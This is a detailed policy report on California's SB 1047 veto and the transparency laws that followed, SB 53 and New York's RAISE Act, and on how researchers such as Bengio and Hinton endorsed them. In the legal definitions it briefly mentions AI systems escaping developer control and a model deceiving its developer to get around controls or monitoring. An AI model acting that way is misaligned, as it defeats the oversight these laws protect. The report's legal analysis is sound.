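# Why AI researchers backed transparency laws in 2025 after California's SB 1047 failed

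## SB 1047, its veto and the two bills that followed

In 2024 and 2025, the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills to address the risk that the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems could contribute to mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The first, California's SB 1047, would have required AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent such an outcome and let the state's Attorney General sue those who did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The other two, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, became law in late 2025. They mainly require developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the world's best-known AI scientists, backed SB 1047 and then its milder successors.

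SB 1047 was a liability-style bill, which mainly imposes a legal duty to prevent harm, with court action and penalties for developers that breach it. SB 53 and RAISE are transparency-style bills, which mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, with penalties for those that fail to do so or that misreport. Suppose that a company's model helps someone build a biological weapon. Under a liability-style law, a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a sensible actor would take given the risk. Under a transparency-style law, the court asks only whether the company published its plan, followed it, described it truthfully and reported the incident on time. The two types overlap somewhat, since SB 1047 also required developers to publish safety plans, and the version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed also banned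 the release of unreasonably dangerous models.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

All three bills concern frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July hearing, describes these as the most advanced foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that developers train on very broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Its examples included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since overtaken. Because AI has improved mostly through larger training runs, the frontier models at any moment tend to be those that took the most computing power to train, so legislators used computing power to identify them. Each bill starts from a threshold of 10^26 operations, the individual calculations performed in training. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE added a second threshold, a training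 cost of more than $100 million. No existing system had reached the computing threshold when Wiener introduced SB 1047, according to his office.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these laws. *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, prepared for a hearing that September, gives the near-final definition. That definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible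 AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed that June, instead uses the term "critical harm" and sets the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. Deepfakes, biased hiring software and lost jobs fall outside these definitions, however serious, though California was dealing with some of those harms separately.

The committee's evidence that such catastrophes were possible came mostly from experiments. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another experiment, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to select for toxicity instead of against it, and it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. Neither exercise produced a weapon, and the committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the risk of AI escaping human control. It called the resulting difficulty the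 "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. Legislators who act on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave them no time to act.

### Why the states acted

In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, gave two reasons for not leaving AI risks such as a pandemic or a cyberattack to Congress, even though they would cross state lines. In his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, he called Congress "paralyzed" and said President Biden's executive order on AI had an uncertain future. Several large developers had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, but those promises were voluntary. A California law would also bind much of the industry, because by Newsom's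 count the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Congress still had not set national AI rules in 2025, and some in Washington tried to stop states from setting their own. A budget bill that summer included a moratorium that would have largely blocked states from enforcing AI-specific rules, but the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). In December, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed RAISE a week later, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described California and New York as setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree on any.

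### The people

Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig all supported SB 1047. Hinton, who once led AI work at Google, and Bengio, of the University of Montreal, both hold the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for pioneering the methods behind today's AI. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Lessig is a law professor at Harvard. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom the press often calls the "godmother of AI", opposed the bill.

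Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. The city's voters elected him to Congress in November 2026, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Andrew Gounardes sponsored RAISE in the New York State Senate, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the State Assembly. Bores also ran for Congress in 2026 but lost the June primary, according to Strauss's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (2026).

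### SB 1047 in the legislature

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Wiener had already proposed "strong liability" for damage from foreseeable safety risks in an earlier outline bill, which the Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Hinton praised SB 1047 on the day it was introduced and called for "legislation with real teeth".

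Wiener weakened parts of the bill in mid-August, before the final vote, after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsoring groups, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would have to take reasonable care, the most common standard in existing injury law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The Attorney General could seek civil penalties only where a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator, and added a requirement that developers publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions.

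The shift from prevention towards disclosure began a month before the veto, and Bengio and Hinton continued to support the bill as it changed. This is some evidence that they were willing to accept a weaker measure to get a law, although the amended bill still centred on a duty of care. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate on 29 August by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

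### The veto

Newsom returned the bill unsigned on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) made four objections.

Newsom first objected to SB 1047's threshold, which selected models by the cost and computing power of their training. He argued that a law should perhaps be based on a system's actual risks instead. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security" while holding back useful innovation. Second, he objected that the bill didn't consider whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. Third, he wanted rules based on an empirical study of what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving. Finally, he argued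 that the rules for such a young technology would have to adapt as it changed.

None of these objections concerned liability. Newsom did not mention negligence, lawsuits or the duty of reasonable care, and his complaint about "stringent standards" was about which systems the bill covered. He sounded closer to Wiener than to the bill's opponents on enforcement, writing that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors must face severe, clear and enforceable consequences. He also accepted that California might have to act alone and agreed that it could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

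SB 53, the 2025 bill, directly answered only one of Newsom's 2024 objections, the demand for an evidence base. Like SB 1047, it set a threshold of 10^26 operations and applied to a large model whatever its users do with it. Wiener removed liability, although the governor had not objected to it in writing. Either Newsom and the bill's opponents had concerns that the veto message left out, or Wiener gave up liability for other reasons. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, favoured the first explanation. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributed the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbyists, but the group was not a neutral observer, since its affiliated Action Fund had co-sponsored SB 1047. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the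 bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had offered none of this criticism while there was still time to amend it.

### The working group and the two new bills

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help design something better. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named them as Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They went on to lead the California working group. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had argued publicly that SB 1047 would harm American innovation, and ran an AI start-up, World Labs, that had raised $230 million. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025, with transparency and incident reporting among its main themes.

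Bores introduced RAISE in the New York Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June, five days before the Californian report came out. As passed, RAISE fell between the two styles. Most of it dealt with safety plans and incident reports, but it also barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

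In California, Wiener began 2025 with a cautious version of SB 53 that mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies. In July, after the working group had reported, the senator expanded it into a full transparency bill, and ended one message announcing the change with the words "No liability." By September, the Assembly committee recorded, the bill no longer required independent audits from 2030, and its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate, supported it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government, and Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed it as a step towards the principles in their report.

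RAISE reached Governor Hochul only in December. Her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), criticised the June text for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the bill on 19 December on the basis of a chapter amendment, a New York procedure in which the governor and legislative leaders agree on changes at signing and the legislature passes them afterwards. Berman and Oberfield judged that the changes considerably reduced the bill's scope. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The sponsors still called the result stronger than California's law, partly because it created a state office to enforce it and required incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

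Both bills changed substantially before they were signed, so the date of an endorsement matters. In the summer of 2025, RAISE still included a ban on unreasonably risky releases along with its disclosure rules, and the July text of SB 53 was stronger than the one Newsom signed. Support for a disclosure bill also doesn't show that a person prefers disclosure to liability. They may only prefer it to having no law, and by July 2025 Wiener had taken liability out of the California bill. Endorsements alone therefore don't show whether the researchers changed their minds or were responding to a change in the available bills.

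## What each bill required and who could go to court

The laws of 2025 differed from SB 1047 mainly in what a state could take a developer to court for. The change can be seen in four texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it; RAISE, as the New York State Senate passed it in June 2025; the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as Newsom signed it; and the chapter amendment that rewrote RAISE, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

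| | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, or of costly fine-tuned versions | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and over $100 million in total spending on training such models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
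| Harm threshold | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes; comparable harms | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Duty of care or bar on release | Both | Duty to put safeguards in place; bar on release | Neither | Neither |
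| Safety framework | Publish it and implement it as written | Publish it and implement it | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it, in more detail, and comply with it |
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, including contractors, unpaid advisers and officers | None | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | None |
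| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30%; damages on top | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new state office for reports and filings |
| Private right of action | None for victims; employees could seek injunctions | None | None for victims; whistleblowers can sue | None |

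The change from training cost to revenue in the top row affects new companies most. SB 1047 would have fully covered a start-up that raised a billion dollars and spent most of it on training. SB 53 does not require that start-up to publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments until it earns more than $500 million a year. It must still publish a basic report on each model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and respect the law's whistleblower protections. Employees can sue over retaliation, but the company faces no civil penalty for breaking the reporting duties or the ban on misleading statements, because the penalty clauses in SB 53 and the amended RAISE apply only above the revenue threshold.

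### SB 1047 and the duty of care

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. This was a negligence standard. Under strict liability, a developer would have been responsible for any disaster its model contributed to, however careful it had been.

Before training a model, a developer covered by SB 1047 would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Each year, a senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance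 for the Attorney General, including an assessment of the risk that the protocol might not be enough.

To decide whether a developer had been careful, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could therefore have lost in court despite following its protocol, if the protocol was plainly worse than those of its rivals. If it had acted as a sensible developer would, it could have won even after a catastrophe.

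A separate clause barred developers from releasing a model, or putting it to ordinary use, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This was the part of the bill closest to strict liability, because it did not mention care or knowledge. The Attorney General might have argued that a developer broke it by releasing a dangerous model even after careful testing. But a court would still have had to judge how risky the release was, and a harmful outcome alone would not have settled that question. No court interpreted the clause because the bill was vetoed.

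The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. Since the bill covered newly trained models only if they cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalties for those models started at about $10 million and $30 million and rose with the training cost. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), damages with no stated ceiling, and punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. The bill did not specify whose losses the damages would cover. Developers could not use contracts to pass the liability on to their customers, and courts could disregard a corporate structure set up to avoid paying.

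Much of this wording dates from the amendments of August 2024, in which Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, and dropped the planned Frontier Model Division. He also removed the threat of criminal prosecution for perjury, leaving only civil penalties for false statements to the authorities, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Calvin recorded that the amendments also cut a rule on uniform pricing for developers and cloud providers, a requirement to specify tests before training began, and language that named the shutdown or deletion of a model as possible court remedies. A company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's model, meaning further training to adapt it, would have no obligations.

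The limit on penalties was probably the most important of these changes. Under the earlier text, the state could have sought a fine from a developer with a poor safety plan before anything had gone wrong, but after August it had to wait for harm or an imminent threat. It could still seek an injunction earlier, though Calvin noted that California courts grant those only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he described as high but reachable. The amendments kept public oversight by moving the division's main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine. They also made the agency's rules for auditors binding.

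### RAISE in June 2025

"Transparency-style" is a poor description of the June text of New York's RAISE Act. Legislators put its main duties under the heading "Transparency requirements", but these also barred unreasonably risky releases and required companies to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". A company that published everything and reported every incident on time could still break the law by releasing a dangerous model.

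On the day the bill passed, its sponsor listed published safety protocols, incident reports and civil penalties among its safeguards but left out the bar on release (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* mentioned the bar. A reader who knew the bill only from the sponsor's list could easily have taken it for a pure disclosure law.

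RAISE was still milder than SB 1047. It let the Attorney General seek penalties and injunctions, but not damages. Its maximum penalties were fixed at $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train. For a model that cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed $100 million and $300 million. RAISE also made causation harder to prove when a criminal had used the model. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the criminal's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities. That conduct also had to be something that better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced.

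RAISE went further in one respect by expressly covering smaller models made by knowledge distillation if their computing cost exceeded $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

The New York State Senate's first version of the bill, from March 2025, was tougher than the June text in several ways. It required annual audits, protected whistleblowers, and set penalties of 5% and then 15% of everything the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models. The June text's switch to fixed sums lowered the maximum penalty for the largest developers, those that had spent more than $200 million on that computing power. The March text also held a developer responsible for a criminal's acts if its model made the harm "substantially easier or more likely", a much looser test than the one in June.

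### SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets the developer choose the thresholds and precautions. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it secures unreleased models, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't comply with its framework.

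When it releases a model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The Legislature wrote in the bill's opening findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no later section requires them to take it.

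SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines such incidents narrowly. SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to the weights counts only once it has led to death or bodily injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July draft, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described a wider rule that covered any unauthorised access to the weights. Only one of the four kinds of incident in the signed law can occur without anyone having been harmed: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic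 risk.

SB 53 gives some employees a new right to sue if they face retaliation for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. It covers only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Amendments during the summer removed protection for contractors. Once a covered employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) noted that relief is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, although the statute also preserves remedies under other state laws.

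New York then largely copied California. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's law or veto it, and Bores negotiated a compromise. The chapter amendment repealed the June text and replaced it with one that included SB 53's definitions and most of its duties. The new text dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the duty to implement safeguards, and the clause that let the Attorney General seek an injunction for violations of the law's main requirements. Like SB 53, the amended law provides only for civil penalties.

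New York's law kept some differences from California's and added others. A frontier developer in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, and a large developer must describe its framework "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system. Large developers must file a statement with it that names their main owners and contacts, renew the statement every two years and help pay the office's costs. Without a current filing, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office collects information and has no stated power to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous, although the filing requirement resembles a licence.

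New York's office can also write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, so the state's disclosure rules could grow stricter without another legislative vote. But a power over reporting and publication gives the office no obvious way to restore the ban on release. California's agencies have less freedom. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes to who the law covers, but only the Legislature can make them.

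### Audits and penalties in the drafts

Published accounts disagree about whether RAISE required audits when it passed, seemingly because the bill was printed in several versions. The March text required annual third-party audits, but the June text does not. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still wrote that audits were "arguably the most significant difference" between RAISE and SB 53, and it credited RAISE with whistleblower protections that were no longer in the bill. The committee's footnote links to print A, whereas Gounardes identified print B as the one that passed. Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law-firm alert on the signed act, also listed audits among the act's obligations, although the chapter amendment doesn't contain them either.

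The mistake may have affected California's bill. SB 53 did not require audits when it reached the committee that July. The committee cited the passage of RAISE and the California working group's report as signs of how important auditing might be, and compared letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to add a yearly independent audit of whether each large developer had substantially complied with its own framework, and whether the framework was clear enough to judge compliance. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

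The audit requirement lasted less than two months. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of the audits first among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The bill still requires a company to describe how it uses third parties and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing each model. A developer that used no outside evaluators for a model could apparently comply by saying so. Without an auditor, the state has to learn of a broken promise from a whistleblower, an incident or the company's own reports.

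According to the same list, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is accurate but omits the July draft's three levels of penalty. The $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first violation of that kind carried a maximum of $1 million. For an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as a late report, the maximum was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it. The signed law replaced these levels with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on severity. The worst repeat offenders therefore face a much lower maximum than under the July draft, but a company that makes a minor mistake could in theory face a larger penalty.

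### A $2 billion disaster under each text

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue spends $500 million on computing power to train a model. The company publishes a safety framework, follows it and releases the model. A criminal then tells the model to attack a power grid, and the model plans and carries out the attack alone, destroying $2 billion worth of property. Assume each text is in force and the company has no earlier violations.

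If the model had only given a human hacker precise instructions, SB 1047 could still have applied, because its definition of critical harm covered such help with attacks on critical infrastructure. Under the other three texts, a cyberattack counts towards the harm threshold only if the model acts without meaningful human involvement.

Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could sue the company for failing to take reasonable care or for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The company could point out that it had followed its framework, and the state could reply that the framework was inadequate. If the state won, the maximum civil penalty would be $50 million, or 10% of the $500 million. The company would also owe damages, which the bill did not cap and which might in principle approach the full $2 billion. It would owe nothing under the bill if the court found that it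 had taken reasonable care and that the risk had been reasonable when it released the model.

Under the June version of RAISE, New York's Attorney General could also sue, arguing that the company had lacked appropriate safeguards or should not have released the model. The state would have to show that the attack was a foreseeable and probable consequence and that the company could reasonably have prevented or limited it. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $10 million, which is 0.5% of the damage. The Attorney General could also ask the court to order the model off the market.

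Under SB 53 or the amended RAISE, neither state could penalize the company for the disaster itself, because the company published a framework and complied with it. This would be true even if the framework was weak, as long as it covered the required topics and the company described it honestly. The company would still have to report the attack within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and missing either deadline could bring a penalty of up to $1 million in that state.

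Suppose the company promised in its framework to test whether the model could carry out cyberattacks, then skipped the tests to meet a launch date and released the model.

This would give the Attorney General a stronger case under SB 1047, which required developers to implement their protocols as written and treated failure to do so as evidence of carelessness. The maximum penalty would still be $50 million, with damages on top. But to collect the penalty, the state would have to show that the violation caused the harm or created an imminent threat, and the company might answer that the tests would have found nothing. Under the June version of RAISE, failing to implement the protocol would be a violation whether or not it led to the attack, and the maximum penalty would be $10 million.

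SB 53 would now apply as well. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million because the company had not followed its framework, and up to another $1 million for a separate violation if the company had falsely claimed in public that it ran the tests. The amended RAISE would allow $1 million for the broken promise, and up to $3 million for the false statement if the court treated it as a subsequent violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.05% of the damage and 0.2% of what the company spent on computing power to train the model. A company that stood to gain more than that by launching early would have little financial reason to keep its promise, apart from the harm to its reputation and the risk of private lawsuits.

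The disclosure laws have one advantage over SB 1047 in this second case, which is that the state could act as soon as it learned about the skipped tests, even if no attack had happened. It would need to prove only what the company had promised and what it did. SB 1047 allowed much larger penalties, but after the August amendments the state could seek them only once someone had suffered harm or the danger was imminent.

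### Ordinary negligence suits

None of the four texts would give the owners of the destroyed property a right to sue under the statute. They could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, as people do after a car crash. Every version in both states has a clause preserving existing rights and remedies, and New York's ban on private suits covers only violations of RAISE itself. Wiener's phrase "No liability," from July 2025, meant that SB 53 added no new liability for catastrophic harm, but the bill did not give developers immunity.

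The owners would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their losses. If they succeeded, the company might have to compensate them for the full $2 billion, far more than any penalty in SB 53 or RAISE. They could sue even if the company had followed its framework, because neither law makes compliance a complete defence.

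Winning would be difficult, mainly because the company would argue that the criminal who carried out the attack was to blame. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* pointed out that the amended RAISE expressly preserves that argument, while SB 53 doesn't mention it. Calvin, explaining SB 1047's amendments, gave the related example that ordinary injury law would not treat the original developer as having caused the harm if a malicious actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Courts also generally restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a shop that lost a week's trade in the blackout might recover nothing even if the owner of a burnt-out substation won.

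The disclosure laws could make some of these cases easier. A published framework records the precautions the company itself thought necessary, so if the company skipped tests that its framework called for, a plaintiff could use that as evidence of carelessness. A company that had followed a serious framework could use the same document in its defence. Incident reports would be harder to obtain, because both states exempt them from public records requests.

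SB 1047 would have put a state official in charge of enforcing the duty of care and let that official ask a court to step in before anyone was hurt. SB 53 and the amended RAISE leave that duty to general negligence law, which mostly depends on people suing after they have been hurt.

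## Which researchers signed what, from 2023 to 2025

Before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Bengio, Hinton and Russell asked governments to make AI companies legally liable for harm. Lessig joined them in backing the bill in August 2024. Eight months later, all four supported SB 813, a California proposal that instead offered companies some protection from lawsuits. Of the four, only Hinton and Bengio are known to have endorsed the 2025 disclosure bills, SB 53 and RAISE.

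### The 2023 paper on liability

In October 2023, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and more than a dozen others published a paper on how governments and companies should handle AI risks. Their co-authors included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, the computer scientist Dawn Song and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The group wanted companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use. According to Insurance Journal, they also wanted governments to make companies "legally liable" for harms from frontier systems if those harms "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented".

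This is close to the negligence standard that Wiener adopted in SB 1047 the following August, and is weaker than strict liability. But the sentence does not specify whether victims or the state should bring the cases, or what a new law would add to ordinary negligence law.

Insurance Journal reported that some companies were already complaining about high compliance costs and "disproportionate liability risks". Russell called the argument that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies did. The industry's complaints about liability predated SB 1047, but Newsom did not mention liability in his veto message a year later.

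### The four professors and SB 1047

On 7 August 2024, three weeks before the Assembly's final vote, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology".

To support this, the four signers pointed out that the bill did not create a licensing system or require companies to get a government agency's permission before training or releasing a model. They noted that it relied on companies to assess their own risks, and wrote that "it doesn't even hold companies strictly liable" for a catastrophe. The word "even" suggests that they would have considered strict liability reasonable, though they did not ask for it.

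They also warned that it would be a "historic mistake to strike out the basic measures of this bill", one that would become more obvious within a year, once companies released more capable models. They did not list those measures, but elsewhere in the letter they referred to safety testing and "common-sense guardrails", and they singled out whistleblower protection for strong support. They did not mention the Attorney General or financial penalties. It is therefore hard to say whether SB 53, a year later, was the mistake they had in mind. In that bill, Wiener had dropped SB 1047's main legal duty but kept a narrower form of its whistleblower protection.

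The four came closest to defending liability when they answered investors who had dismissed catastrophic risk as science fiction. They argued that if the investors were right, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating" the risks. This argument supports liability better than it supports the rest of the bill. A company whose models never cause a catastrophe will never pay damages for one, but SB 1047 would have required it to pay for tests, records and yearly audits however small the risk turned out to be.

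Opponents also predicted that the bill would drive start-ups out of California. Bengio and colleagues replied that it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and that it would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Large developers had already promised many of the same measures, but the four did not think such promises were enough, because companies had "massive incentives" to break them. They cited Boeing as a warning about self-regulation. They would have preferred federal rules, but Congress was gridlocked. The Supreme Court had also weakened federal agencies by ending Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

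Bengio and Lessig each sent further remarks to TIME, which first published the letter's contents. Bengio worried that companies would not solve these risks on their own "while locked in their race for market share and profit maximization". Lessig said that California was the best place to take an early lead because so many of the top AI companies were there. In a separate article that year, Lessig did discuss liability. He argued that SB 1047 would make open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, safer and more popular with developers, and that both harm and liability for it would become less likely.

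### Support after the August amendments

The four signed their letter eight days before Wiener's amendments of 15 August, so they endorsed a tougher bill than the one Newsom vetoed. On the day of the amendments, Bengio replied in Fortune to an article there by Fei-Fei Li against the bill. In his reply, *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), he again called the bill a bare minimum and a "measured first step". He hoped that "additional key amendments" could meet some of the industry's main concerns while "staying true to the spirit of the bill", but did not say which amendments he would accept or which would go too far.

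He also wrote that society could not let corporations "grade their own homework and simply put out nice-sounding assurances". In the same article, he praised SB 1047, which relied on developers to assess their own models. These positions seem to conflict, though less so given that the bill's yearly audits and duty of care would have let outsiders challenge those assessments. SB 53 as signed has neither, though it does forbid companies to offer assurances they know to be false.

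Li had called for a "moonshot mentality" in AI development, and Bengio replied that a moonshot needs rigorous safety protocols. Many academic critics worried most about the bill's effect on open-source models. Bengio gave the example of a released model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could recall the model. He argued that to comply with the bill, developers of much more powerful open models would have to do more than forbid illegal use in their terms of service. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, but legislators had exempted models no longer under a developer's control so that open-source developers could comply. Bengio welcomed this exception.

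Fortune disclosed at the end of the article that Wiener's office had facilitated it. There is little reason to doubt that Bengio meant what he wrote, since he had signed the joint letter a week earlier. But Wiener's office had an interest in the article's timing and subject, and because Bengio was writing to get a bill passed, the article is weak evidence of which other bills he would accept.

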